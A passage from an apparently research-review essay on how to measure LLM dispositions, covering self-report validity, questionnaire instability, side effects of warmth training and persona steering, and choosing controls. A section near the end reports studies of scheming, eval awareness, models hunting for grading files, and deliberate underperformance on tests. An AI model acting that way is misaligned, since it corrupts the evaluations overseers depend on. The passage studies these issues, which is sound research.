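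Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 2 9B and a very small adapter (rank 1, in a single layer). They classed all of this model's test answers as showing awareness of the trained behaviour. The share was 85% for a model trained to write insecure code and 56% to 66% for models trained to manipulate a user into saying a particular word. They give no figures for the untrained models, so it isn't clear how much of the result came from training. One question simply asked whether the model preferred "risk or safety", which makes a correct answer fairly easy to reach.

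Wang, Engels and colleagues found a mechanism that could explain the risk result. In Gemma 3 12B, the adapter acted almost like a constant steering vector. For a model trained on safe choices, the words most associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Such a vector might move the model towards the general idea of caution, changing both its choices and the words it prefers. The questionnaire score would then change in line with the training, even if the model had observed nothing about its own behaviour.

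That may be good enough for a researcher who only wants a score that changes with behaviour. But a vector that makes risk-related words more likely could also change the answer to "risk or safety?" in a model whose decisions stay the same, much as a bias towards the word "Cooperate" can change a game score. A researcher can check for this by asking the model how people or other AI systems would choose. If those answers shift as much as the model's answers about itself, the manipulation has probably changed how the model talks about risk in general.

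*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used a similar check on 12 models. Each model predicted how often it would do something in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Across nine tests, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same information did just as well, at 0.28. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. A manipulation that changed only this flattering bias would still change a self-report score.

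These results don't contradict the risk experiment. Blandfort and Pawar asked unaltered models in which situations they would misbehave more, while Betley and colleagues trained a strong tendency into a model and then asked the model about it.

#### Reports that change more, or later, than behaviour

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models more harmful in general. To reverse this, they then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. Across all 15 versions, including the base models, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their measured harmfulness.

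The correlation does not show the large gap after the second round of training. The table shows averages for the trivia models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Base models | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured harmfulness** | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| **Self-rated harmfulness** | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings returned most of the way to the base level, but measured harmfulness fell less than halfway back to its base level. The gap was mainly in the two smaller models. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because the harmfulness measure used the worst of ten replies to each prompt, while the self-rating was an average. Still, a researcher who checked only the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the second round of training worked.

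Self-reports can also lag behind behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that learned to make choices for characters with randomly generated preferences. The model began to report those preferences accurately late in training, when its choices were improving only modestly. A questionnaire given earlier in such training could miss a disposition that already affects behaviour.

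Models' self-reports are less reliable about when a behaviour occurs than about what it is. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned this almost perfectly, but did worse than the untrained model when asked whether it had such a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that models often named a trained behaviour correctly but made up the condition that triggers it. This is a problem for studies of cooperation, where it matters whether a model helps everyone or only partners who have helped it.

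Researchers can train models to predict their own behaviour, and *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that such models adjust their predictions when their behaviour changes. But Blandfort and Pawar found that this kind of training also changes the behaviour the models learn to predict, and that the gain in accuracy doesn't carry over broadly to other behaviours.

### Scores that move with order and wording

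A score can also change because the test is unstable, even if the manipulation does not affect the test directly. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues measured this with a set of tests called PERSIST, giving models personality questionnaires in 250 random orders and rewriting each question in 100 ways. Larger models were more consistent, but even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Questionnaires rewritten to suit language models were about as unstable as the originals.

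These figures are for single questions, but a trait score averages several, about nine in one of the questionnaires. If the questions varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question would become 0.1 for the trait score. A persona prompt that moves the score by 2 points easily exceeds that, but a gentle manipulation that moves it by 0.1 doesn't. The variation may be correlated across questions, and averaging would then remove less of it.

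Question order mattered only when the model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation, so asking each question in a new conversation removes this source of error. This precaution matters most for small models, whose answers became much more variable when earlier ones were kept. *CAPE* (2025) likewise found that order had a large effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a common base model for these studies, but little effect on GPT-4 Turbo. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) reports that reversing the answer options can also change scores.

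A manipulation can change how sensitive a model is to question order, so giving every variant the same questionnaire in the same order doesn't fully solve the problem. In Tosato and colleagues' tests, answers varied more when models were given a persona with schizophrenia and less when they were given a Buddhist monk persona. Having models reason before answering also generally increased variability.

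A score can become more stable without becoming more valid. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on essays by people with known Big Five profiles. Fine-tuning reduced the spread of questionnaire answers by about 15% to 33%, which they interpret as greater reliability. However, they calculated the spread across prompts for 32 profiles, one for each combination of high and low traits. A model that followed these prompts perfectly would give opposite answers for opposite profiles, so its spread would be wide. The narrower spread may mean only that the fine-tuned models followed the prompted profiles less closely.

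The fine-tuned models never matched more than 3 of the 32 full profiles. An untrained Gemma 7B also matched 3, and guessing would match one on average. In one condition, Rajput and colleagues included about half of the questionnaire in the training data, with answers suited to each profile. This should have made a high score easier to get, but the models still did no better than the best untrained one. Contamination therefore doesn't always raise a score, though it does make the score harder to interpret.

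### Keeping the manipulation out of the score

Test writers should not see the persona prompt, the training texts or the examples used to build a steering vector. They can work from a broad definition of the disposition and write situations in which it should make a difference. An existing set of items also works if nobody consulted it when designing the manipulation. The replies that Song and colleagues used are a good example, because they answer real user queries and human ratings support their links to traits.

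Test items should also avoid the trait's name and its obvious synonyms. Researchers can check this by asking a separate model to guess what each item measures. If a manipulation moves the score by 20 points with the original wording and 5 with the disguised wording, much of the original shift may have come from the tested model recognising the trait. The disguised items could also be worse measures of the disposition, so they need testing too.

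For open-ended replies, the judge should be a different model from the one that helped create the manipulation. It should use a separately written rubric and not be told which variant wrote each reply. People should also rate a sample, since two language models can share misconceptions. Vaugrante and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade variants of GPT-4.1, which makes shared errors more likely than using a judge from another developer.

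Repeating the test and combining methods makes it easier to see what has changed. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gives each persona an 18-item questionnaire five times, with the items in different orders, and takes the median score for each trait. A language model also scores the same traits separately from open-ended answers. If only the questionnaire score changes after a manipulation, the model may have learned only a new way to describe itself.

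Scores based on actions are usually better than self-reports, provided the actions differ from the training cases. For risk-taking, software can record which lotteries a variant chooses and estimate its attitude to risk without a judge. Researchers should repeat the measurement in a task with different wording, payoffs and subject matter. Kutasov and colleagues did this for misconduct, and their audit distinguished two variants that had scored the same on the original test.

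The risk experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests a clean way to test a questionnaire. Researchers would train one variant of a model on choices that show a disposition without naming it, and a second only on statements that it has the disposition. They would then give both variants the same questionnaire and decisions to make. If the second variant's score rises as much as the first's but its decisions don't change, the questionnaire can't distinguish a model that has the disposition from one that only claims to.

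## What else does the manipulation change?

A manipulation usually changes more than the disposition it targets, and the other changes can affect behaviour independently. Models trained to sound warm make more factual errors, and steering one personality trait can shift another by as much. A researcher who measures only the target trait and the final behaviour will attribute the whole effect to the trait. Controls can separate some of these effects, and a study of warmth training has the most complete set of controls.

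### Warmer models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. They defined warm language as expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, an informal tone and validation of the user.

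To check that the manipulation had worked, the researchers used GPT-2, a small older model, to compare how probable a reply is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". By this measure, warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its variant after two passes. Human raters also found the variants warmer.

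Both versions answered 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised errors by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

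Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks or a false belief to the same questions. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it is London.

| What the user adds | Extra errors by the warm variants (points) |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 7.4 |
| **Admiration or deference** | 5.2 |
| **An emotion (average of three)** | 8.9 |
| **Sadness** | 11.9 |
| **A false belief** | 11.0 |
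| **A false belief and an emotion** | 12.1 |

The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but these averages are between 5 and 12, so the higher figures must come from particular models and conditions.

The larger gap with sad users suggests a changed disposition, since a loss of knowledge alone wouldn't cause more errors when someone is unhappy. But most of the effect appears even when the user has shared no feelings or beliefs, and a wish to spare someone's feelings can hardly explain extra mistakes on plain trivia questions. A false belief adds only 3 or 4 points to the gap, and part of that increase may come from measuring the gap in percentage points. Warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.5, which raises an error rate of 20% to 28% but one of 40% to 51%. False beliefs raised the error rates of both versions, so the same change in odds would produce a larger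 gap in points.

### What the warmth controls rule out

The controls test whether something other than warmth could have caused the errors.

**General ability.** Four of the five warm variants did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU, so lost knowledge could explain much of its error rate. A broad loss of ability is unlikely in the other four, though structured benchmarks like these can miss a decline in open-ended answers.

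The warm variants refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training had not generally weakened their safeguards. That test doesn't cover admissions of ignorance. The researchers excluded replies in which a model said it couldn't answer, except on disinformation, where a refusal counted as correct.

This exclusion could create an apparent loss of accuracy. Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 10. Its error rate is 10 out of 90, or 11%. A variant that answers the first 90 identically but guesses at the rest, getting 8 of them wrong, has an error rate of 18%. The variant knows just as much but guesses more readily, which would be a real change in behaviour, though not one that warmth obviously implies.

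**Length.** Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Longer replies contained slightly fewer errors, and adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth from 7.4 points to 7.0. This adjustment treats all text alike, but part of a warm reply is sympathy. If sympathy takes up 150 characters, the gap in factual content is about 290 characters instead of 143. At the measured rate of 0.32 points per 100 characters, that larger gap would still explain only about 1 point of the extra errors.

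**Cold training.** In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in the same conversations to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't by itself make models less accurate.

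An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported cold training for only two models, with significant differences in about 90% of conditions. Adding GPT-4o lowered that percentage but makes the control more convincing, because the result covers another developer's model. The match is less exact for GPT-4o, though, because the researchers had to lower the learning rate for its cold version to keep training stable.

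**Warmth by prompt.** Prompting the same three models to be warm, without further training, also tended to make them less accurate. The losses were smaller and less consistent than after training, but when prompts included false beliefs, they reached 14 points in Qwen2.5 32B and 12 in Llama 3.1 70B. So the trade-off doesn't require changing the weights. But persona prompts can lower accuracy whatever character they describe, and the study didn't test a cold prompt for comparison.

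#### What they leave open

Cold training pushes models in the opposite direction from warm training. If the original replies were already fairly direct and unemotional, the cold rewrites changed them less than the warm ones did, and the cold variants had less to learn. Adding a neutral control, with replies reworded as much as the warm ones but made neither warmer nor colder, would show whether the amount of change matters. The cold control also omits Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the clearest loss of ability.

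The warm training data may also have taught the errors directly. The rewritten replies contained validating language, which may have taught the models to endorse users' beliefs as well as their feelings. GPT-4o may also have softened facts in the rewrites despite its instructions. The researchers compared 50 of the 3,667 rewrites with the originals. If 3% of all the rewrites contained a factual change, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 22% of the time.

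GPT-4o may also have marked some gentle corrections as agreement. Human ratings supported its marking, but only 235 of the answers people checked came from the four question sets, and those were spread across all the models and levels of warmth. The analysis covers 439,792 answers, but they come from only five original models and five warm variants, so repeating the training runs would strengthen the evidence more than adding questions.

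The researchers saved copies of the models after as many as ten passes through the training data but tested accuracy only after two. Testing the later copies could provide another check on whether warmth causes the errors, because measured warmth hardly rises after the second pass. If errors keep climbing while warmth stays level, continued training must be causing some of them. If errors level off too, the case that warmth causes them becomes stronger.

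The study gives good evidence that this kind of warmth training makes models less accurate, and that the training procedure alone doesn't explain the drop. But it doesn't show that a warmer disposition causes the errors, since the rewrites may have taught the models to validate and guess as well as to be warm.

### Traits that move together

Spillover is a change in a trait the manipulation was not meant to affect. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, measured it in Llama 3 8B and Mistral's open model Ministral 8B. They steered each model up and down on every Big Five trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated the model's interview answers from 1 to 5 on all five.

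The steering vectors for different traits overlapped, so moving along one also meant moving partly along others. For two vectors d₁ and d₂ of length 1, the overlap is their dot product, d₁ · d₂. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. Subtracting the shared part makes them orthogonal:

d₁′ = d₁ − (d₁ · d₂)d₂

The researchers tried several versions of this idea, including one that adjusted all five vectors together until every pair was orthogonal. The table shows the results for Llama. Each result is the rating under upward steering minus the rating under downward steering, and the largest possible difference is 4.

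| Steered trait | Shift in that trait, original vectors | Largest other shift, original vectors | Shift in that trait, orthogonal vectors | Largest other shift, orthogonal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Openness** | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| **Conscientiousness** | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| **Extraversion** | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
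| **Agreeableness** | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| **Neuroticism** | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

With the original vectors, the largest spillover was on average as big as the intended shift. Making the vectors orthogonal reduced it by only about 7%. The adjustment also reduced fluency. When the researchers steered Llama towards low openness, its fluency was around 2.8 out of 5 with most of the adjusted vectors, compared with 3.8 with the original vectors in earlier work.

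Geometry helps explain why spillover persists. Five orthogonal vectors can all overlap with the same sixth direction, g. If g points equally along all five, then g = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅)/√5, and its overlap with each is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If g represents general pleasantness, steering along any of the five would still make the model more pleasant. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim likewise suggest that the traits move along a broader social axis. Their joint adjustment also left each vector close to its original direction, so similar behaviour afterwards isn't surprising.

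Another method removed the overlaps one vector at a time. In Llama, this method shifted the other traits by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the method that adjusted all the vectors together. But it also reversed two vectors, so steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points. In Ministral, the average shift in the other traits was nearly the same with both methods.

A vector named for one trait can mainly change another. After the joint adjustment, Ministral's neuroticism vector changed neuroticism by only 0.1 points but extraversion by 1.1, so any effect on later behaviour would probably have little to do with neuroticism.

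#### Can regression separate the traits?

Researchers can in principle measure every trait and solve for the effect of each one, but this requires variants whose traits change in clearly different combinations. With the orthogonal vectors, steering Llama for agreeableness raised agreeableness by 3.67 and lowered neuroticism by 3.11. Steering for neuroticism did nearly the reverse, lowering agreeableness by 3.13 and raising neuroticism by 3.25.

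Suppose the agreeableness steering raises cooperation by 10 points and the neuroticism steering lowers it by 8. Let a and n be the effects of one point of agreeableness and one point of neuroticism, leaving out the other three traits:

3.67a − 3.11n = 10

−3.13a + 3.25n = −8

The solution is a = 3.5 and n = 0.9, so neuroticism appears to increase cooperation slightly. If the second fall in cooperation were 9 points instead of 8, the solution would be a = 2.1 and n = −0.8, so one point of noise would reverse the apparent effect of neuroticism. Researchers need manipulations that move the traits more independently, as the Big Five adapters described earlier did to some extent.

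In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) report that simply steering several traits at once fails because the steering vectors interfere with each other. They propose making the vectors orthogonal in sequence. The results for Llama and Ministral suggest that all the traits should be checked afterwards, whether or not the vectors are orthogonal.

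#### Spillover from prompts

Some of this spillover could come from the judge, since GPT-4o-mini may rate a pleasant reply highly on every desirable trait. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They asked models to change some of these features in a text and leave the rest alone.

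The score is the unrequested movement divided by the total movement, so 0 means that a model changed only what the user asked for. Llama 3.3 70B had a median of 0.72, the best among the Llama models. By Pythagoras' theorem, its movement along the requested direction was √(1 − 0.72²), or 0.69 of the total, so it moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Rewording the prompt, including telling the model not to change anything else, didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the closest one helped, but it took a lot of computing.

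These are features of text, so we can't use the result to estimate how much a persona prompt changes unrelated dispositions. But it does show that models have trouble changing one thing at a time, even when the measurement is free of judge error. A persona prompt that asks for more agreeableness and no other change may therefore change other dispositions too.

Side effects also depend on the method. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards agreeableness with a vector made it endorse stereotypes more, while training it towards neuroticism made it easier to talk into breaking its rules. Steering it towards anger made it better at protecting private information. The researchers suggest that the angry model revealed less because it gave shorter replies and refused more often. Someone testing the model's discretion could easily mistake this for concern about privacy.

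### When a neutral control isn't neutral

*Persona Cartography* shows why comparing an altered model with the unaltered one may not be enough. Baines and colleagues tested how often Llama 3.1 8B apologised after a user wrongly challenged a correct answer. Their adapter for amplifying agreeableness changed this rate, which seems to fit the trait, but a control adapter trained to leave all five traits alone changed it almost as much.

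Comparison with the control suggests that most of the change in apologies came from the training procedure. Without that comparison, the result would look like good evidence that agreeableness makes a model give in. The control adapter also changed how much frustration Gemma 3 27B showed with impossible puzzles, so the training procedure's effect isn't limited to apologies or to one model.

The cause is uncertain. All the adapters learned from a teacher's replies and from the model's descriptions of itself, and either could have made the model more apologetic. The instruction not to vary on any trait may also have contributed, perhaps by encouraging a bland and accommodating manner. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training one control without the self-descriptions and another on replies the teacher gave without instructions about personality.

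Suppressing agreeableness with a trait adapter also made Llama comply with more harmful requests, although people might expect a disagreeable model to refuse more. The constitution defined agreeableness to include altruism as well as trust and compliance, and suppressing altruism may have mattered more than suppressing the other two. A neutral control would not remove this side effect, because it comes from combining several dispositions under one name.

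### Incoherent text

Strong steering can make replies incoherent, and ordinary benchmarks can fail to detect it. Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its original level for every persona except the one that invents facts, even at steering strengths that made open-ended replies incoherent.

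One likely reason is that the steering applied only to the tokens of the reply. A multiple-choice answer is very short, so errors have little chance to build up. Scores on IFEval, the test of exact instructions, did fall, but only at higher doses than those at which coherence first dropped. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the unsteered model, didn't reliably track the damage either. A variant can therefore pass a capability check even if it can't hold a conversation.

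When a manipulation makes a model incoherent, its choices in a game move towards chance. Suppose a model cooperates 10% of the time, and a high dose makes half of its replies so confused that the software records a random move instead. Its cooperation rate becomes half of 10% plus half of 50%, or 30%, so the model looks kinder. A model that starts at 90% falls to 70% and looks more selfish. In a negotiation, confused replies may prevent a deal, which a researcher could mistake for stubbornness.

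Removing the incoherent replies creates another problem, because the remaining ones may be those the steering affected least. It is better to exclude all the replies at that dose. Banayeeanzade and colleagues kept only methods whose text quality averaged at least 4 out of 5, and treated worse results as failures of the method. A minority of replies can still be incoherent when the average is high, so researchers should also report how many there were.

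Izawa and colleagues also measured how strongly they could express or suppress a persona by intervening at each of five places while keeping coherence at 80 or above. Steering only the three attention heads mentioned earlier gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions occurred when the researchers amplified the personas most relevant to safety in Llama.

#### What a random direction can show

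If a random vector of the same length changes the downstream behaviour as much as the real steering vector does, the trait probably isn't the cause. If the random vector has little effect, general disturbance to the model becomes a less likely explanation.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related test on one Llama and one Qwen model. The researchers added random vectors orthogonal to the steering vector and compared the results with ordinary steering for formality, politeness and sentiment. With ten random vectors, the trait differed on average by only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations.

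Quite large changes to the steering vector evidently leave the target trait mostly intact. That makes side effects harder to control, because vectors that produce the same trait score could still affect other behaviour differently. The test also measured only the target traits and always kept the original vector in place, so it doesn't show what a random vector does alone or how it affects cooperation. A researcher would need to compare the steering vector with several random vectors, each applied alone, on the downstream task, since any one random vector might happen to affect the behaviour.

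### Recognising a test

A variant may behave better because it has become more likely to notice that it is being tested. This is a concern for training against *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers didn't intend. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that such training could greatly reduce covert behaviour in staged tests but not eliminate it. The paper adds that models' increasing ability to recognise the tests complicates the results.

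A model's awareness that it is being tested appears to affect its behaviour directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models behaved covertly more often when this awareness was reduced and less often when it was increased. The talk also describes models searching for the files that would grade their work.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it thinks are real and 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 18.5%. If training then raises recognition to 50% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 12.5%, although the model would still misbehave in 20% of the situations it thinks are real.

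Training for something else can also change how a model reasons about tests. In the joint study, one model had further capability training after its anti-scheming training. On a test of deliberate underperformance, it then underperformed deliberately in 14 of 600 samples, up from 0. In many of those 14, it reasoned about the test's purpose and grading.

Researchers can count how often each variant mentions being tested, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Comparing only the runs that don't mention testing doesn't fully solve this, because the manipulation may have changed what the model mentions. A stronger check is to add or remove cues that a situation is a test and measure the effect on every variant. A persona prompt can itself be such a cue, especially if it names a personality questionnaire.

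### Choosing controls

A control variant should share as much as possible with the target variant apart from the disposition. If the variants are trained, both should use the same prompts, teacher, amount of text and number of steps. The researchers should also check that the control changed the model's weights or text by about as much as the target manipulation did. A control that hardly changes anything will make the target manipulation's side effects look specific to the disposition.

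An opposite variant helps to separate effects that depend on the direction of the manipulation from those that don't. If U is the change in behaviour after raising a trait and D is the change after lowering it, then

directional part = (U − D)/2

shared part = (U + D)/2

In the variants of Llama 3.2 3B that Liu and colleagues trained, for example, training towards Feeling made the model choose the less-tested machine 43.0 points less often, and training towards Thinking made it do so 9.9 points more often. The directional part of these changes is −26.5 points and the shared part is −16.6. Dividing the directional part by the directional part of the questionnaire shift, 21.8 points, gives a ratio of −1.2, which is between the separate ratios of −2.19 and −0.41 reported earlier.

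Comparing opposite variants removes a side effect completely only if both have it equally. The changes they share may also include some of the disposition's real effect, since raising and lowering a trait by the same amount need not change behaviour equally. An opposite variant therefore works best alongside a neutral control.

Testing several doses provides information that a single comparison can't. If the disposition causes the behaviour, a small increase in the disposition score should usually change the behaviour somewhat while the text is still coherent. Damage often appears suddenly at high doses, so a change in behaviour that begins only when coherence starts to fall may be due to damage, though some real dispositions may also affect behaviour only above a threshold.

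| Side effect | How it imitates a disposition effect | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **General effects of training** | The model apologises more, and the target trait gets the credit | Control variant from the same pipeline |
| **Change in style or length** | A terse model looks discreet, or a validating one looks kind | Opposite variant, plus a neutral rewrite of the same data |
| **More guessing** | Fewer admissions of ignorance look like a greater wish to please | Separate counts of wrong answers and non-answers in every variant |
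| **Spillover into another trait** | Lower neuroticism passes for higher agreeableness | Scores on all the traits, with variants that target the others |
| **General disturbance from steering** | Any large change to the activations alters the choices | Several random directions of equal size |
| **Incoherent text** | Random moves look like kindness or selfishness | Several doses, with coherence rated at each |
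| **More recognition of tests** | Better conduct in tests looks like a better disposition | Control variant, with cues to the test added and removed |

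## Does a result from one model apply to differences between models?

A result from one model applies only partly to differences between models. An experiment on one model can show that changing a disposition changes behaviour. But how useful a disposition score is for choosing between existing models also depends on how much those models differ, both in that disposition and in everything else. Even within one model, the result can depend on how researchers changed the disposition.

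### When prompts, adapters and steering disagree

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) used three methods to raise each Big Five trait in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The first was a prompt that showed the model examples of all five traits and told it to adopt one. The second was to train adapters on replies high in a single trait. The third used steering vectors computed from the difference between high-trait replies and low-trait counterparts written by GPT-4.1 Mini. A classifier then rated, from 0 to 1, how far each manipulation had moved its trait.

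Each variant answered 350 MMLU questions, attempted 53 tasks from GAIA (a test for general assistants) and answered ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. The right answer to these ambiguous questions is always "unknown". The bias score is positive if the model's guesses follow stereotypes and negative if they go against them. The table shows the changes in Gemma, with MMLU in percentage points.

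| Trait raised | Bias, prompt | Bias, adapter | Bias, steering | MMLU, prompt | MMLU, adapter | MMLU, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extraversion** | −2.7 | −9.4 | +5.1 | −6 | 0 | −14 |
| **Agreeableness** | −0.3 | −6.0 | −29.7 | −7 | −13 | −45 |
| **Neuroticism** | +7.3 | −14.3 | −29.7 | −8 | −15 | −25 |
| **Openness** | +1.9 | +22.3 | −1.9 | −7 | −9 | −3 |
| **Conscientiousness** | −1.1 | −12.4 | +22.1 | −7 | +1 | −43 |

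When conscientiousness was raised, the bias score hardly changed with the prompt, fell with the adapter and rose sharply with steering. Differences in how much each method raised the trait don't explain this, because the prompt and the adapter raised it almost equally (0.81 and 0.78), while steering raised it by only 0.29. The change in bias per unit of trait was about −1 for the prompt, −16 for the adapter and +76 for steering.

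Agreeableness was the only trait for which all three methods moved the bias score in the same direction. If each method moved the score up or down at random, all three directions would match a quarter of the time, so one match in five traits is about what chance would produce.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from steering damaging the model. Steering changed bias most for the same three traits for which it lowered MMLU most. The agreeable variant lost 45 points, which would put it below the 25% expected from guessing unless Gemma started above 70%, and that is unlikely for such a small model. Agreeableness and neuroticism are very different traits, yet steering them produced exactly the same change in bias, which is easier to explain by damage common to both than by personality.

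Without steering, the prompt and the adapter agree better: they moved bias in the same direction for four of five traits in Gemma and three of five in Llama. Chance alone would produce at least seven matches out of ten about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a common effect.

Handa and colleagues give no steering results for Llama, so they compare all three methods on only one very small model. They also ran each evaluation only once. They conclude that prompts preserve ability better than adapters, but the average MMLU loss in Gemma was about 7 points for both. The methods differed on GAIA, where prompts raised Gemma's accuracy by 6 to 9 points and adapters lowered it by 4 to 8, but with 53 tasks, 8 points is only about four tasks. In Llama, neither method changed MMLU by more than 4 points.

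Changing the base model made as much difference as changing the method. The adapters lowered Gemma's bias score for every trait except openness, but raised Llama's for all five. Because Llama's score rose for every trait, the increase looks like a general effect of the training, but there was no control adapter to test this.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that variants of a model can match on one measure of a disposition and differ on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a plain prompt, fine-tuning and a vector added at every layer each produced the intended emotion in 73% to 75% of open-ended replies. When the model had to pick its current emotion from a list, it chose the intended one 100% of the time with the prompt, 47% with fine-tuning and 2% with the vector. A researcher who compared only the open-ended replies would have thought the variants equally emotional.

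If a disposition has one effect on behaviour, that effect shouldn't depend on how the model acquired the disposition. When a prompt and an adapter make a model equally conscientious but the two variants act differently, either something besides conscientiousness has changed, or the word covers several tendencies that the two methods produce in different proportions. The effect of each prompt or adapter is still real, but researchers can't treat it as the effect of conscientiousness and expect it to hold in other models.

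That reading is more credible when different methods produce the same side effect. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that both a prompt and a vector for joy made Llama easier to talk into breaking its rules. Warmth lowered accuracy whether it came from training or a prompt. But methods can also share a side effect because they share examples, and the three methods in Handa and colleagues' study used some of the same ones.

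### Why a wide manipulation inflates the correlation

Suppose that every method agrees and the slope is trustworthy. As noted earlier, the correlation still depends on the range of scores, and researchers usually spread them much further apart than they would be among unaltered models. If a manipulation multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by u, and leaves both the slope and the unrelated variation in behaviour unchanged, a correlation of r becomes

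r′ = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.30 and u = 3, this is 0.90 / √1.72, or about 0.69. The score now explains 47% of the variance in behaviour instead of 9%, although each point of score has the same effect as before.

The formula also works in reverse. A researcher who finds a correlation of 0.69 among variants with three times the natural spread should expect about 0.30 among real models. The actual correlation is probably even lower, because real models differ in many ways that variants of one model don't, which adds unrelated variation in behaviour.

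A disposition can have a strong causal effect on cooperation but explain almost none of the variation in cooperation between models. Suppose that raising a model's disposition score by 1 point raises its cooperation by 0.5 points, and that unaltered models have a standard deviation of 2 points in the score and 20 in cooperation. A model one standard deviation above average in the disposition then gains only 1 point of cooperation. The score explains (1/20)², or 0.25%, of the variance in cooperation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.05. Researchers would need about 3,100 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

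The same effect would look impressive in an experiment where the variants' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. If other factors gave cooperation a standard deviation of 5 points, the score would explain half of the variance. The effect would also matter to a developer, who could raise cooperation by 5 points by raising the disposition by 10.

The question at the start was how much a score adds once capability is known. If behaviour depends in a straight line on the disposition and on tested capability, and everything else that affects it is unrelated to both, the gain is

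ΔR² = β² · σ_S² · (1 − r_ST²) / σ_Y²

Here β is the effect of one point of score, σ_S and σ_Y are the standard deviations of score and behaviour among the models, and r_ST is the correlation between score and capability test. A within-model experiment can estimate β but not the other three quantities, because the researchers choose the spread of scores and try to keep capability constant. If the score in the example correlated at 0.6 with capability, the gain would fall from 0.25% to 0.16%.

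### How much do unaltered models differ?

The natural differences between models often look small on questionnaires. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared models' Big Five answers with people's. The models' scores overlapped most with people's on extraversion. On the other four traits, the models' scores were generally higher and closer together than people's.

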